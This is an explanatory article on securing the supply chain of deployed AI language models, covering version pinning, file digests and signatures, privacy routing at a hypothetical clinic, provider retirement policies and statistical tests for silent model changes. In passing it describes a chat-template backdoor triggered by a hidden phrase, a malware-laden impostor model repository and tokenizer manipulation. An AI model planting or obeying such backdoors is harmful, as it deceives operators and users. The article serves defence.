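# Model supply-chain controls for deployed AI: pinning versions, verifying model files and routing requests to cloud models

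## What a deployed model depends on, and what can go wrong

An organisation that deploys an AI language model usually relies on one trained by another company or research group. A third party may have repackaged the model, and the software that runs it often comes from yet another source. These files, programs, services and firms form the model's supply chain. Any of them can change or fail after the organisation has tested its system, and an attacker can pose as one of them. Three controls limit these risks for a system already in use: pinning, which means naming the exact version of the model; checking that the model's files are the intended ones; and deciding which requests may leave the organisation for a model that someone else runs.

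Staff at a hypothetical clinic use a correspondence assistant to draft letters and summarise patient notes. It handles about 100,000 requests a month. General letters go to a hosted model, which a provider runs on its own machines and customers reach over a network interface (an API). Patient notes go to an open-weight model, whose published files anyone can download, on the clinic's own server. A small third model on the same server, the detector, marks personal data in each request. Every request passes through a gateway, a service that applies the clinic's rules. The gateway sends the text to the detector, uses the result to choose the letter model or the notes model, fills in the exact model name, forwards the request and logs what it did.

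### From request to answer

When a doctor asks a model on the clinic's server to summarize a patient's notes, the largest component in use is the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produced. Given a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words, coded as integers), the model uses its weights to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process until the summary is complete.

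The tokenizer turns text into those integers and back. It has to match the weights, because each integer must stand for the same piece of text as it did in training. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists tokenizer manipulation as a supply-chain weakness, since an altered tokenizer can split a dangerous string differently. The survey also lists adapters, small add-on files that change a model's behaviour without changing the original weights.

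A model receives a conversation as a single stream of tokens. The chat template is a short program that writes this stream, adding markers to separate the operator's instructions, the user's message and the model's reply. Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* compares two models built on Mistral-7B. Mistral-7B-Instruct uses a pair of instruction markers around each user message, while Zephyr-7B uses a label for each speaker. Either model performs drastically worse with the wrong markers. If the template omits the marker that opens the reply, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

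The configuration is a small file that records the model's dimensions and design. For older networks, it was enough to rebuild the model. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* that some newer designs use mechanisms a configuration file cannot express, so their makers ship Python files along with the weights. If a user loads such a model with the setting `trust_remote_code=True`, those files run with the same privileges as any other local program. The researchers analysed around 45,000 repositories that contain such custom code. A deployed model also depends on the library that loads it. CERT/CC, which coordinates reports of software flaws, described a flaw in versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 of Hugging Face's Transformers library. The library downloaded a remote Python file to the user's disk before checking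 whether the user had consented to remote code.

The serving stack is everything else around the weights that shapes an answer, including the system prompt (standing instructions the operator places before the conversation), the filters on input and output, the code that picks each token, the hardware, and the load balancer that spreads requests over many machines. Users can notice small changes to it. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints in spring 2026 about the company's programming assistant to three changes in the product around the model; the API was unaffected. One change was a system-prompt instruction to keep answers short. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no visible loss in quality. When engineers later removed prompt lines one by one and ran a broader set of tests, one test showed a 3% drop for two different models.

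### Hosted and self-run models

For its notes model, the clinic holds all of these parts on its own disks and can copy, freeze and inspect them. For its letter model, it sends the provider a model identifier, the name of the model that should answer, and gets text back. The provider may run a complex system behind that identifier. Anthropic, for example, serves its Claude models through its own API, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI, on three kinds of hardware that each need separate optimisation, according to its *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025).

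Anyone who rents an open-weight model from a hosting company may be unable to see how it is run. Neumann and Singh argue in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that each party in the chain generally sees and controls only what it manages itself, so the infrastructure around an open model can still be hidden from its users. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports on 189 hosted endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a model) from ten providers, queried every hour for more than four months. The researchers found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. Whether open models change more often than closed ones depends on how many of each they watched, but the result does show that published weights gave those customers no assurance of a stable service. The clinic has more control over its notes model because it runs the model itself, but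 nobody else will check the files for it.

### Changeable names, fixed names and digests

Some model names always refer to the same version, while others can later refer to a different one. A provider of hosted models may offer a snapshot, which names one version, and an alias, which the provider can later point at a newer model. On a site such as Hugging Face, a model's files sit in a repository, and the branch name `main` refers to whatever the owner uploaded last. The owner can also move a tag such as `v1.0.0` to other files. A commit hash always identifies the same revision, which is a single recorded state of the repository. Rule *B615* in Bandit, a tool that searches Python code for security mistakes, flags downloads by `main` or `v1.0.0` and recommends specifying a commit instead.

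A commit hash stays fixed because a computer calculates it from the content. The method is a cryptographic hash function, which takes a file of any size and returns a short string of fixed length, the digest. SHA-256, a widely used one, always returns 256 bits, which people usually write as 64 characters. Here are two tiny files that differ in one byte, the first letter:

| Entire content of the file | First 16 characters of its SHA-256 digest |
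|---|---|
| `hello world` | `b94d27b9934d3e08` |
| `Hello world` | `64ec88ca00b268e5` |

The digests look unrelated, even though the files are nearly identical. NIST's *FIPS 180-4*, the United States standard that specifies the function, calls such functions secure because it is computationally infeasible to find a file that produces a given digest, or to find two different files with the same digest. So if the clinic records the digest of a 20-gigabyte weights file when it tests the model, it can recalculate the digest a year later, and a match means the bytes are the same. For a whole model, it needs a manifest, which lists each file and its digest.

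None of this is available for the letter model, because the clinic never has the file. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), which brings together the G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies, covers this case in its voluntary ingredient list for AI systems. Anyone who fills in the list's field for the model's hash without access to the file should enter the value as unknown.

### Three failures and their controls

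**The model changes without the user's decision.** When a software library changes, it normally gets a new version number, and engineers test that version before they adopt it. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that hosted models break this arrangement, because a provider can update the weights, safety policies or serving infrastructure behind the same address. A change that the provider does not disclose against a named version and date is a silent update. The control is a pin, a reference to one exact version, so that the model changes only when someone at the clinic edits the setting. The notes model also needs a pin, because a server that downloads `main` again at every restart can come back up with different files.

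Pinning a model version does not stop the provider's serving infrastructure from changing. Anthropic's 2025 postmortem describes three infrastructure faults, none of which involved a new model version. In one, some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers configured for much longer inputs on 5 August. This affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, but the share rose after a routine load-balancing change on 29 August and reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Some users were affected more than the average because a conversation sent to a wrong server tended to stay there. On Amazon Bedrock, the share of misrouted Sonnet 4 traffic never passed 0.18%, so customers' exposure to the fault depended on where they bought the model.

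The other two faults were in the code that picks tokens. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts. The other could exclude the most probable next token. Anthropic's usual evaluations missed the degradation that users were reporting, partly because the model often recovers from an isolated mistake. Checking for a changed model name would not have helped the clinic either. The clinic can catch some of this degradation by repeatedly running its own tests, but they have to allow for ordinary variation. FINOS, an open-source foundation for the financial industry, notes in its *Foundation Model Versioning* guidance that outputs vary from run to run even under a pinned version.

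**The files are altered or come from an impostor.** In May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found a Hugging Face repository that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a model that detects personal data and the kind of tool the clinic needs in front of its other models. The repository copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and added an instruction to run a loader script, according to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). On Windows the script used a function named `_verify_checksum_integrity` to fetch a program that steals passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. Within 18 hours the repository was first on the site's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes. This popularity was about the only evidence of trustworthiness a hurried engineer would have seen, and the attacker had very probably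 manufactured it. HiddenLayer considers the numbers almost certainly inflated, and 657 of the 667 accounts behind the likes had names that followed machine-generated patterns.

Some alterations are much harder to notice. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) changed only the chat templates of working open-weight models, so that the template added hidden instructions to the prompt whenever a chosen phrase appeared in the user's message. Without the phrase, the model behaved normally. A digest of the weights alone would still have matched, because the weights were unchanged. The paper also explains how such a file could reach a careful user. Model makers mostly release their weights at full numerical precision, and volunteers then produce the quantized versions, which store the weights at lower precision to make the model smaller and faster. The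 clinic may therefore have no digest from the original maker to compare with the file it downloads.

The control is to check every file against a digest from a source the clinic trusts, and to check the publisher's signature, a cryptographic proof that the holder of a particular key or identity approved those files. The digest's source matters because the impostor's files would have matched the impostor's own digests. Neither check can show that the files were harmless when the publisher released them. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, guidance that New Zealand's NCSC issued jointly with agencies of seven other countries, says that hashes and signatures verify integrity against the source and do not cover modifications from before publication.

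**Request data reaches a party that should not have it.** If a patient's note goes to the letter model by mistake, another company then has a copy on its machines. New Zealand's NCSC advises organisations to find out which vendors can access their data, how those vendors use it, and whether it ends up in a foreign country. The control is privacy routing, which chooses a model for each request based on how sensitive the data is. The gateway should enforce it.

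If the detector misses personal data in a note, the router may send the note to a cloud model, and it cannot be recalled. OpenAI reports that the genuine Privacy Filter, which can run entirely on the user's own machine, finds 98% of the personal data in a standard benchmark, so it misses about 200 items in every 10,000. The model looks for eight kinds of data: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. It does not look for diagnoses, so it could find nothing to mark in a letter about an unnamed patient with a rare disease. OpenAI warns that the model can miss unusual identifiers and recommends human review in medical work.

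The gateway can apply rules only to traffic that passes through it. If a receptionist pastes a patient's note into a public chatbot in a browser, the note bypasses the gateway. To prevent this, the clinic needs egress control, which means network rules that limit which outside addresses its computers can reach.

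## Pinning the version of a hosted model

Every request to the clinic's letter model carries a model identifier, which the gateway reads from a configuration file. To pin the model, an engineer checks whether the identifier is an alias and, if so, replaces it with a snapshot's identifier. On platforms that upgrade models automatically, the engineer also sets the upgrade policy. The gateway then has to log the model version given in each response, and someone has to know when the provider will shut the snapshot down. How much protection this gives depends on the provider's rules, which differ between companies and have changed over time.

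### What the names refer to

Before the Claude 4.6 generation, the name of each Anthropic snapshot ended in a date, as in `claude-opus-4-5-20251101`. The Claude API also accepted a short alias, `claude-opus-4-5`, which pointed to the most recent snapshot of that version. Names from 4.6 onwards have no date. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, `claude-opus-4-6` is itself a snapshot with fixed weights and configuration, and Anthropic releases any updated version under a new name. The clinic could therefore leave `claude-opus-4-6` in its configuration file but would have to replace `claude-opus-4-5` with the dated name. The same model can have a different identifier on another platform. Amazon Bedrock puts `anthropic.` in front of the name and, for some models, a prefix such as `us.` in front of that, so an engineer should copy the identifier from the list for the platform in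 use.

OpenAI has also moved away from dates, with less explanation. Older models have dated snapshots such as `gpt-5-2025-08-07` and `gpt-5.4-nano-2026-03-17`. From July 2026, OpenAI's *Changelog* announces the main models under undated names such as `gpt-5.6-sol` and `gpt-6.1-sol`. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the reference page for another of these models, lists `gpt-6-astra` as the only snapshot or alias, so the clinic could pin nothing more exact. The page describes snapshots as a way to lock in a version, which suggests that the name will keep referring to the same version, but it lacks the explicit promise that Anthropic makes for its dateless names.

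OpenAI also uses the word "snapshot" loosely. It applies the word to `chat-latest`, a name that follows whatever model ChatGPT currently uses and that OpenAI released or updated five times between May and October 2026. The company recommends its numbered models for production, but a number in the name doesn't guarantee that it refers to a fixed model. In March 2026 OpenAI pointed `gpt-5.3-chat-latest` at the model then in ChatGPT, and `gpt-5.6` is an alias for `gpt-5.6-sol`, the largest of three models in that family.

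Google divides its Gemini names into stable models, which it supports for production use, and auto-updated aliases, which always point to the latest stable model. For Gemini 2.0, the alias `gemini-2.0-flash` points to the stable version `gemini-2.0-flash-001`. For Gemini 2.5, Google's table (in a version that covers models released up to May 2026) lists `gemini-2.5-pro` as both the alias and the stable version, so a caller who wants to stay on one version has no separate name to use. Preview models, which Google releases before the stable version, have even weaker guarantees.

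Developers currently cannot keep an app on one version of the language model built into Apple's devices, according to an Apple engineer's reply in the Apple forum thread *For Model Control & Metadata*. The engineer said that the model changes with operating system updates and that developers should run their own evaluations to catch prompts that have stopped working. An organisation that manages its own devices could delay those updates, but this would also delay the security fixes in them.

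### Upgrade policies

On Microsoft's Azure cloud, the version is a setting of the deployment, the customer's own configured instance of a model. The customer also chooses what happens to that setting over time. For standard deployments, Microsoft offers three policies:

| Policy | When Microsoft makes a newer version the default | When the current version retires |
|---|---|---|
| Opt out of automatic model version upgrades | Nothing changes | Requests fail until the customer picks a supported version |
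| Upgrade once new default version becomes available | The deployment moves to the new default | The deployment moves to the current default |
| Once the current version expires | Nothing changes | The deployment moves to the next available version |

Microsoft notifies customers at least two weeks before a new version becomes the default, and they can switch back to the previous major version until it retires. Two weeks is short for a clinic that wants a doctor to read a sample of letters from the new model before patients receive any.

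Only the first policy fully pins the version. The third keeps the version until it is retired, then replaces the model on a date Microsoft chooses, whether or not anyone has tested the successor. The first is the better choice for the clinic's letters. If everyone overlooks the retirement notice, staff get error messages and write letters by hand for a day, whereas poor letters from an untested model could go out for weeks before anyone noticed. A service for which an outage is the greater harm, such as a telephone line that answers urgent calls, might reasonably choose the third. Under any policy, the engineer should confirm the version in the deployment's details or through Azure's management interface, because the policy may have changed it since the last check.

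### Logging the version that answers

In May 2025 Google redirected the dated model name `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25` to a newer model, `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-05-06`. Developers who had expected the dated name to keep referring to the same model complained on Google's forum. In the thread *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, one reported that requests that used to take 20 seconds now took more than five minutes. Another posted the response their application had received after requesting the March model, and its `model_version` field contained the name of the May model.

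The user who started the thread accepted that Google's documentation allowed preview models to change without notice, but argued that a model with a date in its name should be an exception. Google had disclosed the redirection in its announcement of the May model, which is quoted in part in the forum post *What is the status of Gemini Pro 03-25 (free) -> 05-06 remapping?* (2025). Customers therefore learned of the change when it happened and had no time to prepare. The user who wrote that post had also seen the free version of the model switch to the new one shortly after the release and then, on 7 May, show the old name again. Google later redirected the May model to `gemini-2.5-pro`, according to a reply in *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?*.

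A gateway can easily catch this kind of change. It logs the time, the identifier it sent and the version named in the response, and raises an alarm when the identifier and version differ from the pair the clinic approved. Each response needs its own entry because a daily check could have missed a switch back and forth between versions. The log also helps with the first task, since a test request to an alias may return the name of the snapshot behind it.

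### From release to shutdown

Suppose the clinic had pinned `gpt-5-2025-08-07` on the date in its name. Ten months later, on 11 June 2026, OpenAI moved the model from "active" to "deprecated" and gave notice that it would shut down on 11 December 2026. Requests to the model work until the shutdown and then fail. The pin would therefore last 16 months, including 183 days after the notice. The alias `gpt-5` shuts down on the same day, so using it instead would give the clinic no extra time.

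The clinic would have had less than those 183 days to test the successor. OpenAI now recommends `gpt-6.1-sol` as the replacement, which it released on 29 September, 110 days after the notice. OpenAI must have revised its recommendation since the notice. A customer who waited for that model had 73 days to test it, and one who moved in June had to choose an older model.

OpenAI's minimum notice of six months applies to generally available models. Specialised variants, such as those for coding, get at least three months, and preview models can get as little as about two weeks. Safety or compliance concerns can shorten any of these periods. The published rules do not obviously cover every case. On 14 October 2026 OpenAI gave three months' notice that it would shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions on 14 January 2027, and it states no reason for the shorter period. A customer who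 had pinned `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14` and planned around six months' notice would have had half that time.

Anthropic has shortened its notice periods for retiring models. On its older page, *Model Deprecations*, with entries up to September 2024, it promised at least six months' notice and committed at launch to keeping each model available until a stated date at least a year away. On its current page, *Model deprecations*, it promises 60 days' notice. According to the history on that page, practice changed roughly between January 2025, when Claude 2 customers received six months' notice, and August 2025, when Claude Sonnet 3.5 customers received 76 days. Anthropic still publishes an earliest possible retirement date for each active model, usually about a year after launch. For Claude Haiku 4.5 that date was 15 October 2026. The model is still active, but Anthropic could give 60 days' notice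 at any time.

| Kind of model | Minimum notice | Recent case |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, generally available | 6 months | `gpt-5-2025-08-07`: 183 days |
| OpenAI, specialised variant | 3 months | `gpt-5.3-codex`: 182 days |
| OpenAI, preview | Can be as short as 2 weeks | `gpt-5.5-cyber-preview`: 88 days |
| Anthropic, publicly released | 60 days | `claude-opus-4-5-20251101`: 60 days |

Google announces a stable model's retirement date only after it has released the next stable version. One month before that date, it blocks new access, which a team may not notice because its existing system still works. In *Gemini-2.5-pro returns "no longer available to new users"*, a developer reported that a new project received an error for `gemini-2.5-pro` while Google still listed the model as available. If the clinic tests in a separate project, it should create that project and use the pinned model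 there early, so that it can still compare the old model with a new one in the final weeks.

Retirement notices can go to the wrong person or to nobody. Anthropic emails customers who use a model through the Claude API, but it tells those on cloud platforms to check the dates themselves, and Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud set their own schedules for the Claude models they operate. OpenAI's interface for listing models has an optional `shutdown_date` field, which the gateway can read every day. Anthropic's usage page can export a breakdown of requests by API key and model, which an engineer can search for forgotten scripts that still use a model due to retire. The clinic should plan for the 60 days or less that some providers allow for switching models, because choosing and approving a replacement takes much longer than editing the identifier.

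### What a pin leaves free to change

Pinning a model version fixes its weights, but Anthropic states that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling code around a snapshot can still change. It also states that when a previously stable model starts to behave differently, an infrastructure update is the most likely cause.

OpenAI's *Changelog* lists several changes in 2026 to models whose names stayed the same. On 3 February, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster by changing the software that runs it, without changing the weights. On 13 March, it fixed a bug in how GPT-5.4 handled images and told customers they did not need to do anything. On 25 September, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, it fixed a more serious image bug in both models and advised customers who send images to run their evaluations again. A customer who had tested GPT-6 Luna on scanned referral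 letters on 23 September would have had results for a system that changed two days later.

Defaults can change as well. OpenAI caches prompts to make repeated requests cheaper. On 29 May it lengthened the default storage time for organisations that had not arranged zero data retention, from in-memory storage to 24 hours. The clinic's answers would have stayed the same, but OpenAI might have kept the clinic's text for longer. The clinic should set such values explicitly in each request wherever the provider allows it.

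The API has its own versions, separate from the model's. Anthropic removed the `temperature` parameter, which controls how much randomness goes into picking each token, from the 21 October 2026 version of its API. A clinic that set a low temperature to keep its letters uniform would get errors after moving to that version, even if it kept the same model. The engineer should therefore record the API version next to the model identifier.

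#### Three faults in August 2025

The three infrastructure faults that Anthropic described in its 2025 postmortem show how much a model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. Some of them affected customers who had pinned Claude Sonnet 4 by its dated identifier, `claude-sonnet-4-20250514`.

The routing fault, which sent some Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers, lasted longest. Engineers deployed a fix on 4 September, which reached all of Anthropic's own platform on 16 September and Amazon Bedrock on 18 September. At its peak, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Because each person sends many requests, a larger share of people were affected, and about 30% of those who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. On Google's Vertex AI, fewer than 4 requests in a million were misrouted. If the clinic had sent 50,000 letters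 a month to Sonnet 4 through Anthropic's own API, even the initial rate of 0.8% would have misrouted about 400 letters a month.

The second fault began on 25 August with a wrong setting on the Claude API servers that use TPUs (Google's AI chips). An optimisation meant to speed up the software occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that did not belong in the answer. This caused the stray Thai and Chinese characters, as well as obvious syntax errors in code. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the change. It did not affect customers on other companies' platforms. Anthropic did not publish the share of traffic affected. It has since added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

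The third is the best example of how a fix can cause damage. To pick a token, Claude's sampling code keeps only the most probable candidates, typically up to a combined probability of 99% or 99.9%, and draws one of them at random. The model computed the probabilities in 16-bit arithmetic, but the compiler, which translates the code for the chips, moved some steps to 32-bit arithmetic for speed. As a result, two steps that should have agreed on the most probable token sometimes disagreed, and the code dropped that token. Anthropic had found a case of this in December 2024 and worked around it. On 26 August 2025 it deployed a proper fix for the precision mismatch and removed the workaround, which it no longer thought necessary.

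The workaround had been hiding another bug. To find the most probable tokens quickly, the code used an approximate method that returned completely wrong results for some combinations of model and batch size (the number of requests a server handles together). The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the fault could come or go when engineers switched on debugging tools. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Claude Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there on 4 September. It did the same for Opus 3 on 12 September, after user reports that fitted the pattern, and for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although nobody had reproduced the bug in that model. Anthropic didn't publish the share of traffic affected by this fault either. It then replaced the approximate method with an exact one, which slightly changed the behaviour of pinned models. Anthropic warned that the correct version might include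 slightly different tokens near the cut-off and that a few users might need to adjust their settings.

Customers' reports mattered because Anthropic's engineers often could not look at the bad answers. The company's privacy rules limit their access to conversations that users have not submitted as feedback. A clinic that keeps its own log of prompts and answers can send the provider a specific example, after removing anything about a patient.

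#### Changes in the product around the model

Anthropic's account of the spring 2026 complaints about Claude Code concerns models that already had the new fixed names, mainly Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Anthropic identified two changes besides the prompt that asked for shorter answers. In one of them, on 4 March, it lowered the default reasoning effort, which sets how long the model works on a problem before answering, from high to medium because long waits made the program look frozen. Users found the assistant less intelligent, and most kept the new default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to see. Anthropic restored the old default on 7 April.

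The other change, on 26 March, was meant to delete the model's earlier reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the program deleted it again at every later turn, which made the assistant forgetful and repetitive. The bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of automated test. Anthropic's engineers took more than a week to find it and released a fix on 10 April.

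The trouble came from Claude Code, which sent the API a lower effort value, a damaged history and a different system prompt. The API itself was unaffected. The clinic would do better to have its gateway call the API directly with its own system prompt and effort level, and keep both in the same file as the model identifier. If it buys a finished assistant instead, the vendor controls those settings and the clinic's pin covers only part of what it has tested.

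### What a customer can verify from outside

In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined how well providers document changes of this kind. Their Silent Updates Scorecard has 29 questions in seven groups: version names, changelogs, the match between a company's chatbot and its API, retirement, the link from safety evaluations to deployed versions, reproducibility, and support for outside monitoring. They applied it to nine companies that offer their own models through an API. Four separate questions covered seven hosts that serve models from several developers. The evidence came from documentation, terms of service, ordinary API responses and archived copies of older pages, all of which any outsider can see.

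The nine companies averaged 16.4 points out of 37, with scores ranging from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. One researcher did all the scoring, and a co-author audited the evidence but did not rescore the companies, so a difference of a point or two means little. The scores measure only disclosure, so a low-scoring company may change its models less often than a high-scoring one.

All nine companies the paper covers put version numbers or dates in their model names, but only five document an identifier that a customer can pin. Two publish a central list of the snapshots that their aliases currently refer to. Eight keep a public changelog, and two of those eight flag changes that bear on safety. The names are confusing, and the paper itself is inconsistent about them. It cites `claude-sonnet-4-6` as an alias in one passage and describes names of that generation as fixed in another. Under Anthropic's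 own rule, they are fixed.

The clearest case of a moving name is `deepseek-chat`, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The name has been available continuously since May 2024, and Abraham and Bucknall traced ten documented releases behind it over nineteen months. DeepSeek recorded them in its public release notes, so they were not silent updates as the paper defines them. But a customer who never read the notes would have been switched to each new release without editing anything.

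None of the nine companies lets a customer trace an API response back to the safety evaluation of the model that produced it. For example, OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 calls the tested systems `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main`, while the API offers `gpt-5-2025-08-07`. The report does not state which dated snapshot produced its results, so the clinic in the example above could have kept its pin for 16 months without being able to show that the published safety results applied to the pinned model. Anthropic came closest, by stating that it ran the evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7 on the final released snapshot, but some of its figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest across several internal versions.

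Hosts also differ in how they run a model and when they retire it. Azure applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own API does not, so the same GPT-5 model can behave differently on each. Of the seven hosts, only Together AI discloses the numerical precision at which it runs each model. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon Bedrock listed it for another 143 days. A clinic that needs more time to test a replacement can gain some by moving the old model to another host, but it would have to test the old model again there.

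A provider's contract terms may also restrict how a customer can check its statements. Abraham and Bucknall read the terms of six of the nine companies as restricting benchmarking, either outright, as Cohere's do, or through clauses on competing products that could extend to benchmarking. Such clauses seem unlikely to affect a clinic that tests its own letters, but they could deter independent researchers whose published comparisons the clinic might otherwise rely on.

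The host Replicate identifies each deployment by a hash of its content, and older versions remain callable under their hashes. The hash resembles a digest, but a Replicate customer has no model file from which to recalculate it, as the clinic can with its own copy of its notes model. Only Replicate can know whether the machine that answered a request had loaded the matching content. Abraham and Bucknall therefore go too far in concluding that an evaluator who records the hash can later verify that the served model is bit-for-bit identical to the one evaluated. They raise this same objection to dated identifiers, whose appearance in an API response is only the provider's assertion.

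The hash still gives a stronger guarantee than a date. As long as Replicate calculates it from the content and serves the model it identifies, nobody can quietly put a new model behind an old identifier. Google could not have redirected its March preview under such a scheme without breaking it. Faults like Anthropic's would remain possible, since a misrouted request or a compiler bug can spoil an answer without changing the stored files. To verify the model, the customer would need the files, in order to recalculate the hash, and proof that the serving machine had loaded them, such as an attestation, a statement signed by the hardware about the software running on it. A customer who has neither can only test statistically whether the answers have changed.

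## Testing whether a hosted model has changed or been swapped

The clinic's log records the version that the provider names in each response, but the clinic cannot inspect the system itself, only the letters it returns. A letter that differs from last month's is weak evidence of a change, because the same system rarely writes the same letter twice.

Most of this variation comes from sampling, the random draw that picks each token. A caller can often reduce it by setting the temperature to 0, so that the software always takes the most probable token. Some variation remains even then because chips round the numbers they add, so a sum depends slightly on the order of the additions, which varies with the type of chip and the number of requests a server handles together. When two tokens are almost equally probable, rounding can change which one is picked, and everything after that token can differ.

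Some providers do not allow a temperature of 0. According to *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026), one accepts only 0.6. In 270 trial calls, the study found four cases in which a setting did not behave as documented, including a limit on answer length that one model exceeded 39-fold. An engineer should try each setting on the endpoint being tested before relying on it in a test.

An experiment in June 2026, described in *the name is not the model*, shows how misleading single answers can be. The experimenter sent 100 harmful requests to a preview version of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, and repeated them three days later. All 100 answers differed between the two runs, and in 36 cases the model complied in one run and refused in the other, but it complied with 57 requests in each run. Over the following days, under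 the same dated version name, it complied with 35, then 39, then 19. Chance alone would almost never produce a drop from 57 to 19, so something had changed, which was detectable only from the totals.

### A fixed set of task prompts

The clinic can build its own test from prompts that resemble its real letters, with invented patients. Each prompt comes with checks, for example that the letter has the right name and appointment date and mentions no medicine that the prompt left out. A letter passes if it meets every check. Simple code can do much of the checking. If a hosted AI model does the rest, a change in that model will look like a change in the letter model, so the clinic should instead use a doctor or a model whose files it holds.

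The number of prompts needed depends on how small a fall the clinic wants to detect. Suppose 95% of letters pass now, and the clinic wants to detect a fall to 90%. With *n* prompts for each version, an observed pass rate has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, where *p* is the true rate. The standard error of the difference between the two observed rates is the square root of the sum of their variances.

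The clinic raises an alarm when the observed difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If nothing has changed, this happens 5% of the time, which is the test's significance level. The clinic also wants an 80% chance of noticing a real fall, called the test's power. For that, the true difference has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond the alarm threshold, or 2.80 in total. Solving for *n* gives:

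*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

With rates of 0.95 and 0.90, this is 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0900) / 0.0025, or about 430 prompts per version. The same formula gives very different numbers for other falls:

| Pass rate falls from 95% to | Prompts per version |
|---|---|
| 85% | about 140 |
| 90% | about 430 |
| 92% | about 1,060 |
| 94% | about 8,150 |

Such a test can therefore rule out serious damage with a reasonable number of prompts, but not a slight decline. If the clinic runs the same prompts on both versions, it can use somewhat fewer by counting only the prompts whose results differ (McNemar's test). If 7% of the prompts newly fail and 2% newly pass, about 280 prompts are enough to detect the same five-point fall.

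A swap that greatly lowers accuracy takes far fewer questions to detect. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that offer access to well-known models without documenting where the answers come from. On a benchmark of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% correctly through Google's own API and about 37% through each of the three resellers they tested. By the formula above, sending about 14 questions each to Google's API and a reseller would usually reveal a gap this large.

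Pass rates can also hide a change in the kind of answer. *RADE* (2026) recommends measuring the share of prompts whose outcome type differs between consecutive versions. For the clinic, the types might be "wrote the letter", "refused" and "asked for more information". A difference isn't necessarily a fault, since the new version may be right to ask, but it shows staff which prompts to read. The clinic still needs the checks, because this measure misses letters that got worse without changing type. *RADE* also recommends a fresh set of prompts at each update, because a fixed set covers only the kinds of request people had already thought of.

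### False alarms in repeated tests

If the clinic runs its test every hour, it will run 720 tests in 30 days. At a 5% significance level, about 36 of them (720 × 0.05) will raise an alarm even if nothing has changed. Staff who receive more than one false alarm a day will soon stop reading the alarms.

One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. Each hourly test then uses a significance level of 0.05/720, or about 0.007%, and the chance of even one false alarm in the month is at most 5%. The alarm threshold rises from 1.96 to about 3.98 standard errors, so each test needs about 1,280 prompts to keep its 80% power. That is more than 900,000 requests a month for a clinic whose normal traffic is 100,000. A daily test needs about 870 prompts after the correction, or about 26,000 requests a month.

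The clinic can instead repeat any test that raises an alarm, and act only if the second test raises one too. Two independent tests both give a false alarm 0.25% of the time, or about twice a month with hourly testing. The chance that both detect a real fall to 90% drops to 64%, but if the fall lasts, testing an hour later may detect it.

However, tests that share a baseline are not fully independent. If the original 430 letters happened to pass at 97% when the true rate was 95%, every later comparison, including the repeat, will be more likely to raise an alarm. The clinic should therefore collect a baseline several times larger than each later sample.

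### Model equality testing

A task test detects only changes that affect its checks. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) proposed testing the text itself, and most later methods build on it. The tester collects answers from a reference and from the endpoint, then checks whether both sets could have come from the same system. The reference can be a copy of the published weights run by the tester, or the same endpoint at an earlier date. For its letter model, the clinic would need to use the endpoint's earlier answers.

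In their main experiment, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, so 250 answers per side. They measured the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which both have the same token. The test then combines three averages:

distance = similarity within the reference + similarity within the endpoint's answers − 2 × similarity between the two

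Suppose two answers from the same source agree at 20 of 50 positions on average, while answers from different sources agree at only 14. The distance is 20 + 20 − 2 × 14 = 12. If the endpoint served the reference model, all three averages would be close to 20 and the distance close to 0. To see how large a distance chance can produce, the tester shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and recalculates the distance each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance at least as large as the real one, the test raises an alarm.

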